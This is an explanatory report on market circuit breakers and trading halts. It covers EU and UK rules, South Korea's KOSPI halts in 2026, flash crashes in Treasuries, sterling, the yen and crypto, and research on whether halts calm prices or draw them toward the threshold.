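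The guidelines also call for two reference prices unless the venue can show its regulator that one is enough. Suppose a share opens at €50, and the venue allows a move of 10 per cent from the opening price and 3 per cent from the last trade. A drop straight from €50 to €48 would break the second limit. A slow slide would break only the first, once the price fell below €45. The American price bands for single shares have no fixed reference price such as the opening price.

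Trading venues in the EU do not have to publish the exact thresholds for their halts. IOSCO gives the usual reason for this, which is that a trader who knew the threshold could trigger a halt on purpose, for instance when the price was moving against them. Secrecy should also make it harder for traders to rush to sell just before a halt. But the secrecy is probably incomplete, because Xetra has interrupted trading so often that a firm could estimate its limits by recording every interruption.

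EU lawmakers revised the law after the 2022 energy crisis. Venues must now be able to halt trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves. They must also publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their main settings. If a venue fails to halt a disorderly market, national regulators must be able to step in.

In April 2025 ESMA published draft technical standards to put the revision into practice. They would turn much of the 2017 guidance into binding rules, including a written method for setting limits that venues review every year. Venues would publish the minimum length of a halt but send the detailed settings only to regulators. ESMA had also proposed that venues publish annual information on how their breakers had triggered. It dropped the idea after several respondents warned that the information could mislead investors, and some said it could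 help manipulators.

The draft would replace the standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which were still in force in September 2026. In October 2025, the Commission announced that it would postpone 115 planned financial measures until after 1 October 2027. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non essential level 2 acts* (2025) lists some of these measures, including several under the same law but not the circuit-breaker standards.

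The UK kept the 2017 standards when it left the EU. The FCA's version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires UK venues to have "mechanisms to manage volatility" but sets no percentage thresholds for halts.

### Who must be told about a halt

Under ESMA's 2017 guidelines, a trading venue should immediately publish the start of a halt, the type of halt, any extension and the end, through the same channels it uses to publish prices. Traders and rival venues therefore learn of the halt at the same time.

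Since January 2018, EU law has also let regulators coordinate a halt across venues. A venue that matters for a share's liquidity must be able to notify its national regulator when it halts trading. The regulators can then decide together whether other venues should stop too, until the first one reopens. Most two-minute auctions would end before officials in several countries could confer, so the procedure suits long halts, while the American system of automatic halt messages also works for short ones.

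IOSCO's last recommendation is weaker still. It says that venues in the same country should communicate "as appropriate" when a halt triggers, and that communication between countries "may be appropriate". One agreement it cites, between the Brazilian exchange and CME Group, requires each to tell the other immediately if a contract listed on both stops trading, but the exchange that is told decides what to do.

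### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has two automatic curbs. The milder one, the sidecar, suspends program trading for five minutes when futures on the KOSPI 200 index have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute, while other share trading continues. Program trading means buying and selling baskets of shares by computer, often against index futures. The full circuit breaker stops all share trading on the KOSPI, the country's main market, for 20 minutes once the KOSPI index has been at least 8 per cent below its previous close for a minute.

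The breaker triggered at 9:03 a.m. on Friday 6 November 2026, three minutes after the market opened. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap in the Korea Times, attributed this to a fall in technology shares on Wall Street. Investors there feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres.

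Yonhap counted this as the year's tenth halt, but it may have been the eleventh, because The Korea Times called both the 13 July halt (*Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026) and the 28 July halt the year's seventh. The table shows nine of the halts.

| Date in Seoul | Halt began, Seoul time | New York time | Reported cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | 11:19 a.m. | 9:19 p.m., 3 March | Conflict in the Middle East |
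| 8 June | Soon after 9:00 a.m. | Soon after 8:00 p.m., 7 June | Fall in US chip shares, fear of higher interest rates |
| 26 June | 12:10 p.m. | 11:10 p.m., 25 June | Profit-taking in technology shares |
| 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | 12:51 a.m., 7 July | Profit-taking in technology shares |
| 13 July | 1:28 p.m. | 12:28 a.m., 13 July | US and Iranian strikes |
| 28 July | 10:14 a.m. | 9:14 p.m., 27 July | Doubts about spending on AI |
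| 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | 11:31 p.m., 28 July | Doubts about spending on AI |
| 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 11:38 p.m., 14 October | Doubts about AI, US inflation |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 7:03 p.m., 5 November | Fall in US technology shares |

The March halt was the seventh in the KOSPI's history, according to The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*, so there had been at most six before 2026. At least ten more followed within the year. The KOSDAQ, South Korea's second share market, has its own circuit breaker, which had triggered three minutes earlier that morning.

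Investors could in principle have sold US-listed funds that hold Korean shares during these halts. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which relays a Rio Times report on the October halt, warns that such funds may keep trading while the Seoul market is halted. Their prices may then drift from the value of the shares they hold, and their spreads may widen. But all nine halts in the table happened during the evening or night in New York. Only the November one fell within the regular evening session for US shares, which ends at 8 p.m. During the others, the funds could trade only on the few platforms open overnight.

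UA.News gives no fund prices from the halt, and a gap between a fund's price and the last prices in Seoul would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $100 a share at the previous close in Seoul and $92 when the halt began, and the fund then traded at $89. If the Korean shares reopened 11 per cent below the previous close, the fund's price had been accurate and Seoul's last prices were out of date. If they reopened 8 per cent below it, the fund's sellers had accepted $3 a share less than the holdings were worth to sell early. The won may also have moved in the meantime, which would change the fund's value in dollars.

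Futures prices from a weekend in November offer a rough comparison, although Seoul's share market was closed on schedule, not halted. International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026) reports that the KOSPI fell 5.21 per cent on Friday 20 November, and that KOSPI 200 futures then dropped another 7 per cent in their night session. On Monday the KOSPI was down as much as 5.8 per cent during the day and 3.2 per cent shortly before the close. The futures had moved in the same direction but fallen further. Part of the gap may be because the two indices cover different sets of companies.

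The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the sidecar triggered on both days. By then the KOSPI had lost almost half its value since June, and small investors were calling on the government to use its 100 trillion won (about $68 billion) market stabilisation programme. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission had wanted to save intervention for exceptional situations.

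### One rule or many

The best argument for a common rule is that a fall in prices can spread across several markets within a day. IOSCO notes that the crash of 6 May 2010 also hit Canadian shares, and that the turmoil in New York on 24 August 2015 may have been linked to falls in Asia. If one country halts trading and another does not, sellers have a reason to move to the market that is still open. A common rule would also mean that investors who trade in many countries had only one set of limits to learn.

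But a fall of a given percentage is much more common in some markets than in others. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent or more on only 16 days between 1962 and 2021, while the KOSPI fell 8 per cent at least ten times in about eight months. Two chipmakers whose shares tend to move together, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up a large part of the KOSPI, so bad news about one industry can move the whole index. A threshold that is almost never reached in New York may halt trading in Seoul every few weeks in a bad year. Korea had few halts before 2026, which suggests that the year was exceptional, but a common rule has to work in exceptional years too.

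Different opening hours are another obstacle to joint halts. During the Korean halts, the main US share session was closed, so a joint halt would have affected little more than index futures and overnight trading. It would also have stopped Americans from hedging against risks that had little to do with the Korean fall. If every country used the same threshold, a badly chosen one would fail everywhere at once. Separate rules let countries learn from each other, as South Korea did when it added single-share interruptions in 2014 after reviewing the 2010 crash.

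ESMA's compromise, a common method with local limits, seems the better model within a region whose markets are open at the same hours. In October 2023, the year after Citigroup's mistaken sale moved prices in several European countries, ESMA supplemented its guidelines with a briefing for national supervisors on setting the limits. Across time zones, prompt messages between exchanges would help more than a shared threshold. Once US exchanges start trading overnight, a fund of Korean shares could keep trading on one of them during a halt in Seoul, and IOSCO's recommendations would not require either exchange to contact the other.

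## Sudden crashes in markets that never close

Korean shares trade mainly on one exchange, whose rules can halt trading in them. Currencies, US government bonds and crypto-assets trade almost around the clock on competing venues, and nobody has the power to halt all of those venues at once. Prices in these markets have also crashed and recovered within minutes, which raises the question of what ends a crash when no halt is available.

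### Why nobody can call a halt

Most currency is traded directly between a dealer, usually a bank or trading firm, and a customer or another dealer. In *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, counted 60 or 70 electronic trading platforms. The market is open 24 hours a day, five and a half days a week. No rule requires the platforms to have trading halts, and two of the main ones, EBS and Thomson Reuters Matching, had none in 2016. Dealers have no formal duty to quote prices either, so each sets its own limits and withdraws when it reaches them. Currency futures are an exception because they trade on CME Group's exchange, which pauses them automatically.

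US Treasury securities, the bonds and notes the federal government sells to borrow money, trade in a similar way. Dealers trade the newest issues with each other on private platforms such as BrokerTec and eSpeed, and deal with customers one to one. Futures on these securities had circuit breakers, but the platforms for the securities themselves did not, according to a joint staff report by the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies.

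Crypto exchanges never close, and they operate under many different legal systems. Some, like Binance, are companies that hold their customers' assets. Others are "decentralised", meaning they run on public blockchains and let anyone trade without giving a name. Chitra (2025) argues in *Autodeleveraging* that emergency intervention would be nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange. Hyperliquid, the largest hybrid exchange, leaves some operations to a small group that can intervene, but only on Hyperliquid itself.

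### Treasury yields, 15 October 2014

Bond yields fall when prices rise, so this event was a sudden jump in bond prices. At 8:30 a.m. in New York, the government published slightly weak retail sales figures. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, although the previous two years' data suggested that figures this weak would lower it by about 0.02. Over the next hour, the number of orders waiting on the trading platforms dropped sharply. Then, with no further news, the yield fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent between 9:33 and 9:39, and was back at 1.99 by 9:45.

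Trading volume in those 12 minutes was six to ten times its usual level, while the orders waiting to trade were worth about a fifth as much as usual. Even so, trading never stopped, prices did not jump without trades in between, and the platforms cancelled no trades.

The agencies' staff could see which firms had traded, but found no single cause. No trade was exceptionally large, and the firms' overall holdings changed only modestly in those minutes. More than half of the volume came from principal trading firms, which trade their own money, almost entirely by computer. These firms kept the spread narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts. Banks widened their spreads, and at times offered almost no securities for sale on the main platforms. Some of the trading firms' programs kept quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, while others bought aggressively as prices rose. As in May 2010,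 liquidity fell sharply while volume soared, but the staff did not trace the event to one large order like Waddell & Reed's.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar in less than a minute, shortly after midnight in London. BIS reconstructed the fall from records of the futures exchange and of the Thomson Reuters platform for spot trades (trades for prompt delivery).

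| London time | Futures | Spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Open | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494; spreads barely change |
| 00:07:15 | Ten-second pause begins | Reaches $1.24; spreads widen sharply |
| 00:07:29 | Reaches its daily limit of $1.2217; no trades allowed below it | Still falling |
| 00:07:34 | At the limit | Reaches $1.20; several platforms run out of bids |
| 00:07:41 | At the limit | Trades at $1.1491 |
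| 00:09:29 | Two-minute halt begins | Few orders, wide spreads |
| 00:11:29 | Reopens with a lower limit | Few orders, wide spreads |
| 00:11:57 | Second ten-second pause | Few orders, wide spreads |
| About 00:20 | Settled | Settled about 2.2% below the starting price |

A Financial Times article about French demands in the Brexit negotiations appeared at 00:07:13, after the fall had started, and contained nothing new. BIS could not identify what set off the first sales, but had better evidence on what kept the selling going. Banks that have sold options on the pound often hedge by selling pounds as the price falls, and some customers had left stop-loss orders. Using data from 12 large banks, BIS estimated that hedging and stop-loss orders could have required sales of about £3.5 billion during the fall. Only a little over £2 billion traded on the two venues in the ten minutes around the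 fall.

Time of day also mattered. In data from the days before the crash, BIS found that an extra ten pips of price movement within a minute (a pip is a hundredth of a cent) went with a spread 0.3 pips wider during the day and 2.0 pips wider at night.

BIS also considered whether the futures pauses made the crash worse. Some automated dealers set their quotes from the futures price and use futures to hedge what they buy. Many of their programs stop quoting when a price they rely on goes out of date, and other dealers notice and withdraw too. From the first pause at 00:07:15 until the exchange reopened at 00:11:29, the futures price was free to fall for only about four seconds.

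Frankfurt's smaller venues depend on Xetra's price, and when Xetra halted, trading on them mostly stopped and prices became less volatile. In the sterling crash, some sellers were following hedging formulas or stop-loss instructions, so they kept selling even when few buyers were left.

The effect of the pause is very hard to isolate because of when it began. The pound had just lost more than 1.5 per cent in 12 seconds, enough to make dealers cautious, and was at about $1.24, where the estimated selling by banks and their customers was heaviest. BIS said that it could not separate these influences. In its statistical model of night-time trading, the price move alone could account for the wider spreads in the first minute. After that, spreads were wider than the model predicted, and for much of that time futures were stuck at their price limit or halted. This is some evidence against the limit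 and the longer halt, though BIS warned that the model explained only a small part of the usual variation in spreads.

More than a year later, the Financial Conduct Authority concluded in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* that investment banks and other dealers had amplified the crash by leaving the market. This finding fits both explanations, because dealers could have left in response to either the loss of the futures price or their own losses.

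Afterward, some firms cancelled or repriced trades by private agreement. Some derivatives contracts depended on the lowest valid price, but nobody had the authority to decide what it had been, and dealers feared that agreeing on a figure among themselves would break competition rules.

### The yen, 3 January 2019

This crash also came at a quiet hour, after New York had closed and before Tokyo opened, on a Japanese public holiday. Apple had just cut its revenue forecast. The dollar fell from 108.80 to 104.80 yen in about six minutes, according to *JPY Flash Crash Spells Volatile Year in the FX Markets* (Golovtchenko, 2019). In the worst stretch, it fell 3 per cent in about 30 seconds, and the spread between its buying and selling prices widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen.

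The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) names Japanese small investors as a likely cause. Many had bet against the yen by buying higher-interest currencies such as the US and Australian dollars, and their brokers automatically closed these positions once losses reached a set level. Closing them meant buying yen, which pushed the yen up further and brought other investors to their limits. Half a minute after the US dollar plunged against the yen, the Australian dollar also started to fall, losing 3 per cent against the US dollar in two minutes. Some automated dealers had probably switched themselves off by then.

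This was a modest event compared with sterling's. Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, put it at about five standard deviations, a measure of how unusual a move is, compared with more than 50 for sterling.

### Crypto, 10 and 11 October 2025

Much crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. If a trader puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 worth of Bitcoin futures, a 10 per cent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position after a fall of about 9 per cent, while some of the deposit is left. This forced sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down, which may force the exchange to sell the next trader's position. A chain of such sales is called a liquidation cascade. Chitra notes that some exchanges let traders hold up to 125 times their deposit. At that limit, a 0.8 per cent fall would wipe it out.

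Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position on a crypto exchange. If the price drops 12 per cent before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200 and somebody must cover the missing $200. Exchanges keep insurance funds for such losses. When a fund runs out, they use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who are profiting from the fall and takes part of their profits to fill the gap. Clearinghouses in ordinary finance also share out losses in a crisis, but people make the decisions and courts settle the disputes. Crypto exchanges often can't rely on that process because many users hold their own assets, which makes it hard to recover money later. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), they therefore need a rule that takes effect at the moment of the loss.

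On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that Bitcoin fell more than 14 per cent, from $122,574 to a low of $104,783, and that the smaller token ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance.

Estimates of the forced selling vary widely. CoinShares, which issues crypto funds, put it at $19 billion. The data firm Amberdata, in *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, counted $9.89 billion in 14 hours, 70 per cent of it in the 40 minutes after 20:50 UTC. The true figure may be higher than both, because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. For that reason the Financial Stability Institute, part of BIS, called $19 billion a lower bound, according to Proof of Talk, a crypto industry site. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that some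 customers could not respond because their exchange's interface had frozen. The freeze accidentally halted their trading, but the forced selling continued.

Hyperliquid publishes every forced sale, so *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) could estimate how much further selling each one caused. From 20:50 to 21:20 UTC, each $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about a third of a per cent, which forced about $20 million of further sales. Those would force another $4 million, and so on, for a total of about $124 million. A cascade continues indefinitely only if each $100 million forces at least another $100 million, far more than the estimate for Hyperliquid.

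The main reason may be Hyperliquid's backstop, which takes over failing positions instead of selling them on the open market. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. Garcia Seuma compares it to a circuit breaker and predicts, but has not tested, that exchanges without a backstop would show stronger cascades. His estimate also covers only one exchange, while the price that triggers liquidations depends on trading everywhere, so the cascade across all exchanges could have been much stronger.

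Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total at $2.05 billion of positions, concentrated in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC. Closing a losing bet against a winning one removes both without a sale on the open market, so it doesn't push the price down. But a careful trader who owned Bitcoin and had bet against it as insurance could lose that insurance in the middle of the crash. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by almost half, while Binance's had recovered, and some commentators blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive use of auto-deleveraging.

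### What ended the falls

Treasury prices reversed as large sell orders became visible. The futures exchange shows traders only the ten price levels nearest the current price, and at about 9:39 the price of 30-year futures rose close enough to reveal orders that had been waiting at higher prices. Most of those orders never traded. The staff recorded only that the reversal coincided with the orders becoming visible, but if the orders did cause the reversal, it was enough for traders to see that there were sellers at higher prices.

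The pound probably stopped falling because the selling ran out. BIS's estimate of the sales required by hedging and stop-loss orders levels off at around the lowest price reached. Many dealers told BIS that they were content to have stayed out, even though buying pounds at the bottom would have been very profitable. Some of their programs restarted automatically once prices settled, but many needed a manager's approval. The interruptions lasted between two and 30 minutes.

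The Australian dollar stopped falling when people began buying it. Traders told the Reserve Bank of Australia that banks and large investors had chosen to buy near the low, and the steadier price may then have led automated dealers to return. The Reserve Bank stressed that its data were too limited for a firm conclusion.

Dealers' own limits therefore work differently from a market halt. They protect the dealer but remove a buyer while the sellers stay, whereas a halt stops both sides at once.

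These four recoveries don't show that markets recover well enough without halts, because the sample leaves out crashes that never reversed. Sinclair counts a crash as a flash event only if the price returns close to where it started. The Swiss franc, by contrast, only partly reversed its jump on 15 January 2015. The Swiss central bank stopped holding down the currency, which rose about 41 per cent in 20 minutes and then gave back over 60 per cent of the gain in the next 20. BIS credits the central bank with steadying the market by trading within a price range. But the jump began with real news, so no halt could have brought back the old price.

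### US shares at night

US share trading is moving towards round-the-clock hours. The exchanges' own overnight sessions are due to start in December 2026, but the two daytime halts will not apply to them because both work only during the main session. Instead, temporary price bands that the SEC approved in August will cover individual shares. The E-mini already trades through the night with its 7 per cent limit.

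If bad news at 2 a.m. sent the E-mini down to that limit, futures could fall no further, but shares and ETFs could keep falling within their bands. Firms that use futures to price and hedge them would lose both the price and the hedge, as some sterling dealers did, at an hour with few other buyers. The share market has an advantage over currencies because the bands will bind every US exchange, so a seller blocked on one can't simply move to another. But no automatic rule would stop all shares together until the main session opened at 9:30.

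## Whether halts calm markets or make them more volatile

The E-mini recovered after a five-second pause in 2010, but Treasury prices recovered in 2014 without one, so a recovery is weak evidence that halts work. A halt begins only after prices have moved violently, so the minutes after it will usually be more volatile than an ordinary afternoon, whatever effect the halt had. They may also be calmer than the minutes before it, because violent moves tend to fade. Researchers can't observe the same afternoon without the halt, so they use other comparisons, such as times when prices nearly triggered a halt, calmer weeks, or shares that kept trading.

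There are also few market-wide halts to study. The US rule has stopped trading only six times since 1988, and the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy says this is why academics have turned to theoretical models.

Halts may also change traders' behaviour on days when none occurs. If traders sell early whenever an index nears its threshold, some of the damage falls on days when the index recovers before reaching it, and a study of actual halts alone will miss that damage.

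### How a halt could help or hurt

The main theoretical argument for halts is based on the limits of the orders that traders use. Suppose a share is falling fast, and a fund would buy 100,000 shares at $42 but none at $47. A market order buys the shares at whatever price is available when it arrives, which might be $40 or $47. A limit order at $42 keeps the fund from paying more than that, but the fund doesn't know how many shares it will get, and it is most likely to get all of them if the price is falling to $38. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, showed that because neither type of order lets buyers take account of everything they need to know, a large enough wave of selling can push prices far from the level informed buyers and sellers would have agreed on.

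A halt can help if buyers learn during it roughly what price they will pay. An exchange can publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and an auction can then fill everyone's orders at one price. Greenwald and Stein claim only that properly designed circuit breakers may help. Their argument also applies only when selling is heavy enough to overwhelm ordinary trading, because a halt doesn't help buyers who can already trade at a predictable price.

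The main argument against halts is the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam's model predicts that traders will sell early when they expect a halt. Fewer buyers are available then, so the same sales move the price further. A discretionary halt should cause less early selling, because traders don't know exactly where the trigger is.

Some economists treat a falling market like a run on a bank, in which people sell because they fear that others will sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares it to the run on Silicon Valley Bank. A halt interrupts such a run, but the prospect of a halt gives people another reason to sell quickly. In the paper's analysis, the best design depends on how likely traders are to run short of cash now and later, and under some conditions a market is better off with no circuit breaker.

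### A model in which nobody panics

Most of these theories start with a market that already works badly, but *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) starts with one that works perfectly, so any harm in its model must come from the circuit breaker itself.

The model covers one trading day and has a single share, which stands for the whole market. The share pays one dividend at the end of the day, and all investors see the same news about its size. Group A forecasts the dividend correctly, while group B is wrong and, in the main case, too pessimistic. The two groups know that they disagree, and they trade because of it. In the main case, group A borrows from group B to buy more shares than it could otherwise afford. Both groups avoid any position that could leave them with nothing.

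Without a circuit breaker, the price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the share is worth:

price = 1 ÷ (a/A + b/B)

A and B are the prices that would hold if each group existed alone, and a and b are the groups' shares of total wealth. If the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while the pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

The circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5 per cent from the open. At that moment the relation changes:

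price = the smaller of A and B

In the example, the price drops to $98, even though pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth. Once the market closes, an optimist who has borrowed to buy shares can't sell them if bad news arrives, and could lose everything. So no optimist will stay in debt through the closure, and the shares they sell must go to the pessimists, who will pay only $98.

The optimists see this coming and start to repay their loans before the price reaches the threshold, which means selling shares as the price falls. Chen and his co-authors calculated the effect for a market whose underlying volatility is 3 per cent a day:

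| | A quarter of the way through the day | Three-quarters of the way through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most that the breaker lowers the price | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Daily volatility at the threshold, with the breaker | 6% | 4.5% |
| Daily volatility without it | About 3% | About 3% |

In the model, the magnet effect means that, at a given price, the chance of hitting the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes is higher with a circuit breaker than without one. A regulator who based the threshold on price swings from before the rule existed would therefore underestimate how often the breaker would trigger, especially if the threshold was tight.

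The jump in volatility is larger when there are fewer pessimists. When they own a tenth of the wealth, the price is normally close to the optimists' valuation and has to fall almost all the way to the pessimists' valuation as the halt threshold nears. When they own half, the price is already about halfway between the two valuations, so it has less far to fall.

The circuit breaker does some good in the model by making days with a gap of more than 6.5 per cent between the highest and lowest prices rarer, although days with a gap of 4.5 to 6.5 per cent become more common. It also stops the mistaken group from betting on its mistake for the rest of the day, but this has a tiny effect. The optimists end the day with 90.36 per cent of the wealth on average, compared with 90.43 per cent without the circuit breaker.

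One limit on applying the model to real halts is that its market stays closed until the end of the day, whereas a US Level 1 halt lasts 15 minutes. The effect shrinks as the closure gets shorter, so a 15-minute halt should do much less damage.

The result also depends on how large a loss is possible during the closure. In the main version, the dividend could in principle fall to almost nothing before the market reopens, so nobody is willing to borrow. Chen and his co-authors also tried a version in which it could lose no more than about half its starting value in a day. The main results held when optimists owned 30 or 60 per cent of the wealth, but reversed when they owned 90 per cent, the share used for the main calculations. In that case, the circuit breaker raised prices and lowered volatility. The magnet effect in the model is therefore less robust than its headline figures suggest.

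In the journal version of the paper, the model also predicted that near the threshold, trading would be heavier and sharp drops would become more likely than sharp rises. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) concluded that a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole worse or better off.

### October 1997, order by order

*Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) examines what traders did during the half-hour halt when the US market-wide rule was first used. The study used NYSE records to rebuild the order books of 100 stocks at half-hour intervals from Friday 24 to Wednesday 29 October, and compared them with the same days of the week in July and September.

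Goldstein and Kavajecz found little evidence that a halt brings in buyers. Investors could still send and cancel orders during the halt, but few did either. The average number of shares that investors were bidding for fell slightly, from 109,138 per company to 107,163. Four of the 100 companies had no waiting buy orders when the halt began, and 15 had none when it ended. Some new buy orders arrived close to the last price, which might have helped the market to reopen, but there was less demand at lower prices. Goldstein and Kavajecz point out that many investors may not have known that they could still send orders.

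The 1997 halt was a poor test of Greenwald and Stein's argument because it gave buyers almost no new information. The NYSE published price indications for only a few stocks before reopening, since most had no large order imbalance.

Liquidity fell most on the Tuesday, when prices rose. The table compares the spread between investors' best buy and sell orders in the order book with the spread quoted by NYSE specialists, the floor traders responsible for each stock.

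| Average spread | Monday 27 October | Tuesday 28 October | Wednesday 29 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' waiting orders | $0.75 | $2.90 | $0.57 |
| Quoted on the exchange | $0.22 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Many of Monday's orders had expired at the close, and investors did not replace them on Tuesday morning. Specialists and floor brokers supplied enough liquidity to keep spreads normal. Goldstein and Kavajecz could not tell whether investors stayed away because of Monday's fall or because they feared another halt. The shortage of sell orders may also help explain why prices rose so fast on Tuesday, since there were few to absorb the buying.

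Goldstein and Kavajecz also looked for a magnet effect before the first halt. The Dow came within about six points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m., turned back, and reached it at 2:36. They compared the half-hour before each of those moments with an earlier half-hour in which the index was falling but still far from the threshold. In the last nine minutes of both approaches, investors cancelled unusually large buy orders, and sell orders became more numerous. The earlier half-hour also had large sell orders but no similar cancellations, so part of the apparent magnet effect was due to the falling market.

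The SEC staff were also undecided about the first halt. Shares fell faster as it approached, at 0.03 per cent a minute compared with 0.01 per cent in the morning, but trading volume on the NYSE did not rise as it should have if investors were rushing to sell. The Dow also rose about 70 points in the 11 minutes after 1:59, which should not have happened if there was a strong magnet effect, with the approaching halt pulling prices down.

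The second halt, unlike the first, would end the trading day. Almost all the firms the SEC staff interviewed said that it had a strong magnet effect and that reaching it had become practically inevitable. Firms that needed to adjust hedges before the close moved their selling to futures, where they could trade faster, and share prices followed futures down. Average spreads on S&P 500 shares were 0.46 per cent between the two halts, compared with 0.31 per cent four days earlier. One firm lost over $1 million because it couldn't close an options position in time. The firms could not say whether they would have sold as heavily if the second halt had been only another pause.

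### Tests in the laboratory and other markets

Laboratory experiments avoid the measurement problem because researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) did this in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* and found that participants traded earlier when the market might close, as Subrahmanyam had predicted. However, participants in an experiment may behave differently from fund managers.

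Chen and his co-authors studied E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, including those on days when the index moved towards the threshold but never reached it. According to Vereckey, they found that volatility and trading volume rose as the market got closer to the nearest circuit breaker. Volatility also rose faster close to the threshold, as the model predicts. But volatility usually rises after a large fall whether or not a halt is near, so this pattern alone can't show how much of the increase came from the rule.

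Daily price limits offer many more cases to study than market-wide halts, because single shares hit them often. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could normally move no more than 7 per cent in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit was weak. This pattern fits buyers' fear of missing out better than the usual explanation, which is that sellers are frightened.

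In Spain, a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction of about five minutes. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect there.

| Study | Market | What happens at the threshold | Magnet effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ackert, Church and Jayaraman | Laboratory | Market closes | Yes, participants traded early |
| Goldstein and Kavajecz | US, first halt of 1997 | 30-minute halt | Some signs, partly explained by the falling market |
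| SEC | US, second halt of 1997 | Market closes for the day | Possibly |
| MWCB Working Group | US, March 2020 | 15-minute halt | No |
| Chen and colleagues | E-mini, 2013 to 2020 | 15-minute halt, or closure at 20% | Yes, in volatility and volume |
| Cho and colleagues | Taiwan | No trading beyond the limit that day | Yes for rises, weak for falls |
| Abad and Pascual | Spain | Auction of about five minutes | No |

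The effect seems to appear mostly where reaching the threshold would stop people from trading for a long time. That makes sense, since few people will accept a bad price to avoid a five-minute wait. But there are too few studies to settle the matter, and they use different methods. The two studies of the current US rule seem to disagree, but their findings are compatible because they measured different things. The Working Group found that the index neither settled near the 7 and 13 per cent levels nor rushed towards them, while Chen and his co-authors found that trading became more erratic as the index approached them.

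A halt's effect may also depend on what triggers it. In the theoretical model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered at a set price draws the price toward that level, while a halt triggered by a set amount of volatility has less of this effect. Chen similarly told Vereckey that a rule based on price alone was probably not a great idea, and that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading.

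### China's four days

In response to violent swings in Chinese share prices in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent fall in the index from its previous close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would end it for the day.

The rule first applied on Monday 4 January 2016, and the index hit both thresholds that day. After the 15-minute halt, it reached the 7 per cent threshold in only seven minutes of trading. On Thursday 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed for the day 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

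In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined prices, volatility and trading on the two days, including how A-shares, which trade in yuan, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency, affected each other. They concluded that the circuit breakers had failed. Few people dispute that, but there are at least two explanations for the failure.

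One explanation is that China's thresholds were too tight. Chinese shares normally swing more than American ones, so a 5 per cent fall is less of an emergency there. Chen would have set the band wider than in the United States, and his model implies that a tight threshold triggers more often than past prices would suggest. The thresholds were also very close together. When trading restarted after a 5 per cent fall, everyone knew that a further fall of two points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who had to sell had good reason to do it immediately.

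The other explanation is that the rule itself was at fault. Most mainland shares already had a 10 per cent daily price limit, so closing the market at 7 per cent could prevent only about three more percentage points of decline, while stopping everyone from trading. In Chen's model, any threshold that closes the market for the day creates some selling pressure, however wide the gap.

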